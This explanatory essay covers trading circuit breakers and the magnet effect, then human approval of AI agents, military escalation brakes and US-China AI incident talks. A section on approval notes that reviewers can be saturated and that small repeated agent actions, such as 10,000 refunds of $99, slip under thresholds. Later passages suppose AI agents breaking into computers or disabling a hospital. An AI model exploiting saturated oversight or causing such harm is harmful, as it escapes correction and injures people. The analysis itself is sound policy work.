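The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015. After heavy falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower, and exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade as a single share. Market makers price such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds and limit their risk by trading those shares. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were themselves paused, so market makers could do neither, and many stopped buying. Some funds lost a third of their price within minutes, though the shares they held had fallen far less. Pauses then interrupted trading while some prices were recovering.

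Each pause followed the rule, but the rule paused each security separately, even though arbitrage linked their prices. A market-wide halt would have stopped trading in the funds and the shares they held at the same time, but that required the S&P 500 to fall by 7%, and it did not fall that far that day. Afterwards, the exchanges agreed that a paused share should resume trading only when its main exchange reopens it with an auction.

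American exchanges are now extending the price bands to overnight trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) covers trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which was expected to begin on 6 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The lower limit is normally 20% below the lower of the day's closing price and the last price at 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 p.m., it may trade overnight between $72 and $120.

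Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches its night-time limit, though trades outside the band remain impossible. The share's main exchange may halt trading until the night session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. But somebody has to notice the trouble and decide to act, and a share can fall nearly 20% at night without any pause.

### China's abandoned circuit breaker

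China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the first halt came 12 minutes after the opening. Trading then resumed for about two minutes before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

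The 5% limit was tight for a market as volatile as China's. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 5% would almost never happen. With a standard deviation of 2.5%, it would happen about once in 44 trading days. The limits were also close together. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had reason to hurry. The American limits of 7% and 13% are three times as far apart.

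*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, examines prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and also concludes that the circuit breaker failed. Investors' worries about the economy and the currency also contributed to the falls, and after a brief recovery the market fell much further in January without any circuit breaker.

### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

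Traders call the rush to sell before a trading halt the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of the effect to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which nobody can do with a real market.

The effect arises because a halt makes shares riskier to hold. A trader who has bought $100,000 of shares with $20,000 of her own money and borrowed the rest can accept the risk as long as she can sell at any moment. If trading stops and resumes 20% lower, she loses all $20,000. This gives her a good reason to reduce her holding before the halt, and the price has to fall until someone else is willing to own the shares while the market is closed. The fall brings the halt closer, which gives the next trader a reason to sell. In the model, prices are generally lower with a circuit breaker, and they become more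 volatile as they near the limit.

Chen and colleagues then looked for this pattern in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest limit. As the distance shrank, trading increased, prices became more volatile and large moves were more often downward. The rise in volatility was steepest just before the limit. This agrees with the model but does not fully confirm it, because a market close to a 7% limit has usually just fallen a long way, and investors would be nervous after such a fall even if no halt were coming.

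Some of the evidence in favour of halts comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body, which concluded that the American halts of March 2020 helped relieve pressure on the market. According to Global Trading's summary of the study, prices steadied and became more informative after trading resumed, and traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation's members design and run these halts, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

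*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examines nine trading halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, as the magnet effect predicts. But in most of the nine cases, trading volume fell and the market became more stable.

The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues used every trading day over several years, nearly all of them without a halt. The other two studies examined the few occasions when trading stopped, all or mostly in one exceptional month. Closing prices from that month do not settle the question either. On three of the four American days, the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts did not end the falls on those days, but the falls might have been faster or deeper without them.

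Hui Chen, the model's lead author, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the limit in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends wider limits in more volatile markets, and triggers that respond to evidence of disorderly trading instead of price alone. A large fall can be a correct response to bad news, and a halt in that case only keeps people from trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that a halt triggered by volatility draws prices toward it less than a halt triggered by a price level does. Exchanges would still have to test such a trigger.

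Halts are easier to justify in runs, when people sell mainly because they expect others to sell. A pause gives buyers time to arrive and lets everyone check whether bad news is true, and the five-second pause in 2010 may have worked this way. Pauses do little for a trader who must sell to repay a loan. Chen and colleagues find that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, and Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, still call the tool poorly understood. Exchanges have good reason to keep halts for extreme falls, but the evidence does little to support triggering them at falls close to the ordinary range.

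### When a person has to approve

Requiring human approval also halts a process until somebody agrees to continue. It works best when there are few decisions, waiting does little harm, and the person has evidence that the machine did not use. The officers who checked the false missile warning in 1979 could ask staff at the radar stations whether they had detected any missiles. An approver who sees only the machine's summary has no such check and will usually agree with it.

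Approval stops working when there are too many requests, even if each one is easy. A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. If a company's AI agents produce 600 an hour, the company needs 20 reviewers. A single reviewer would have six seconds for each request. Reid and colleagues include this among the failures that worry them, since oversight can become saturated before people can intervene.

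Companies can reduce the load on approvers by requiring approval only for actions above a certain size. An agent might pay refunds of up to $100 by itself and send larger ones to a manager. This works well for a single bad decision but can miss a cascade of small ones. If a fault makes the agent pay 10,000 refunds of $99, it pays out $990,000 without any approval. Approval should therefore also depend on a running total, so that the agent needs a manager's approval to continue after paying, say, $5,000 in an hour.

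Human approval is not a realistic safeguard for responses that must come within a second, but people can decide beforehand which responses the system may give, how large they may be, and when it has to stop. They can also require approval for steps that cannot be undone. For example, a ship's defensive gun has to fire at an approaching missile without waiting for the captain's consent, but there is usually time to get consent before striking the port the missile came from.

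### If only one side pauses

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human approval may only delay escalation in a war unless something can halt the systems on all sides, since one commander's pause to think does not stop the enemy's systems.

In a simple exchange between two sides, one side can stop the cascade by limiting its own responses. Suppose each side's system answers every attack with one that is 1.5 times as large. The loop gain is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so the attacks grow quickly. If commanders on one side cut their responses to 0.4 times the attack they received, and the other side changes nothing, the loop gain falls to 0.6 and the exchange dies down. Any response smaller than two thirds of the attack received would also end this exchange.

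The side that shows restraint receives 15 strikes for every ten it makes. Restraint also works only if the other side's system reacts to attacks. A system built to exploit every opening would keep attacking, and then the Center's argument holds. The argument also holds when many parties are involved, because one party can do little about the others.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers for the battlefield. Treaties would require every military AI system to track a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, all the systems would pause or reduce their attacks but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center cites the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent.

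The proposal's main weakness, which the Center acknowledges, is that no authority governs both sides, so each army would have to trust the other's software to stop. An aggressor might also stay below the limit while taking what it wanted, so the Center suggests a measure that captures subtler aggression. Because of the magnet effect, a limit that both sides could see approaching might also speed up the fighting. An army that expects a pause has reason to seize ground just before it, as a trader has reason to sell before a halt.

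### Agreements between states and rules within them

Governments have agreed on much less. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification and covers only that final decision. It would allow automatic warning systems and automatic alerts, although a false alarm or a mutual alert can shape the decision. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had committed more broadly to keeping people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.

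Even so, the 2024 statement rules out the most dangerous design, a fully automatic launch system. Neither government is known to have wanted one, which helps explain why they could agree.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

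In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably employ technical staff to do this work. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

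On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. He also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

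Such a channel could shorten the diagnosis, which is often the slowest part of an intervention. If an American company's agent disabled a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might otherwise spend days deciding whether it was an attack while preparing to retaliate. A call is too slow to interrupt programs that respond to each other within seconds, but it might keep the governments from retaliating afterward. The other side would also have to believe the caller, and a government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too. Verifiable evidence would help, but it might expose secrets about the model or the network. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

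In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

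The directive also requires a kind of automatic halt. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. This could keep one malfunctioning weapon from attacking indefinitely. It is less certain to stop an exchange between two countries' weapons, because each response might stay within these limits while the number of responses grew.

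Developers must show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt to it, but they can only guess at the rules in another country's secret software.
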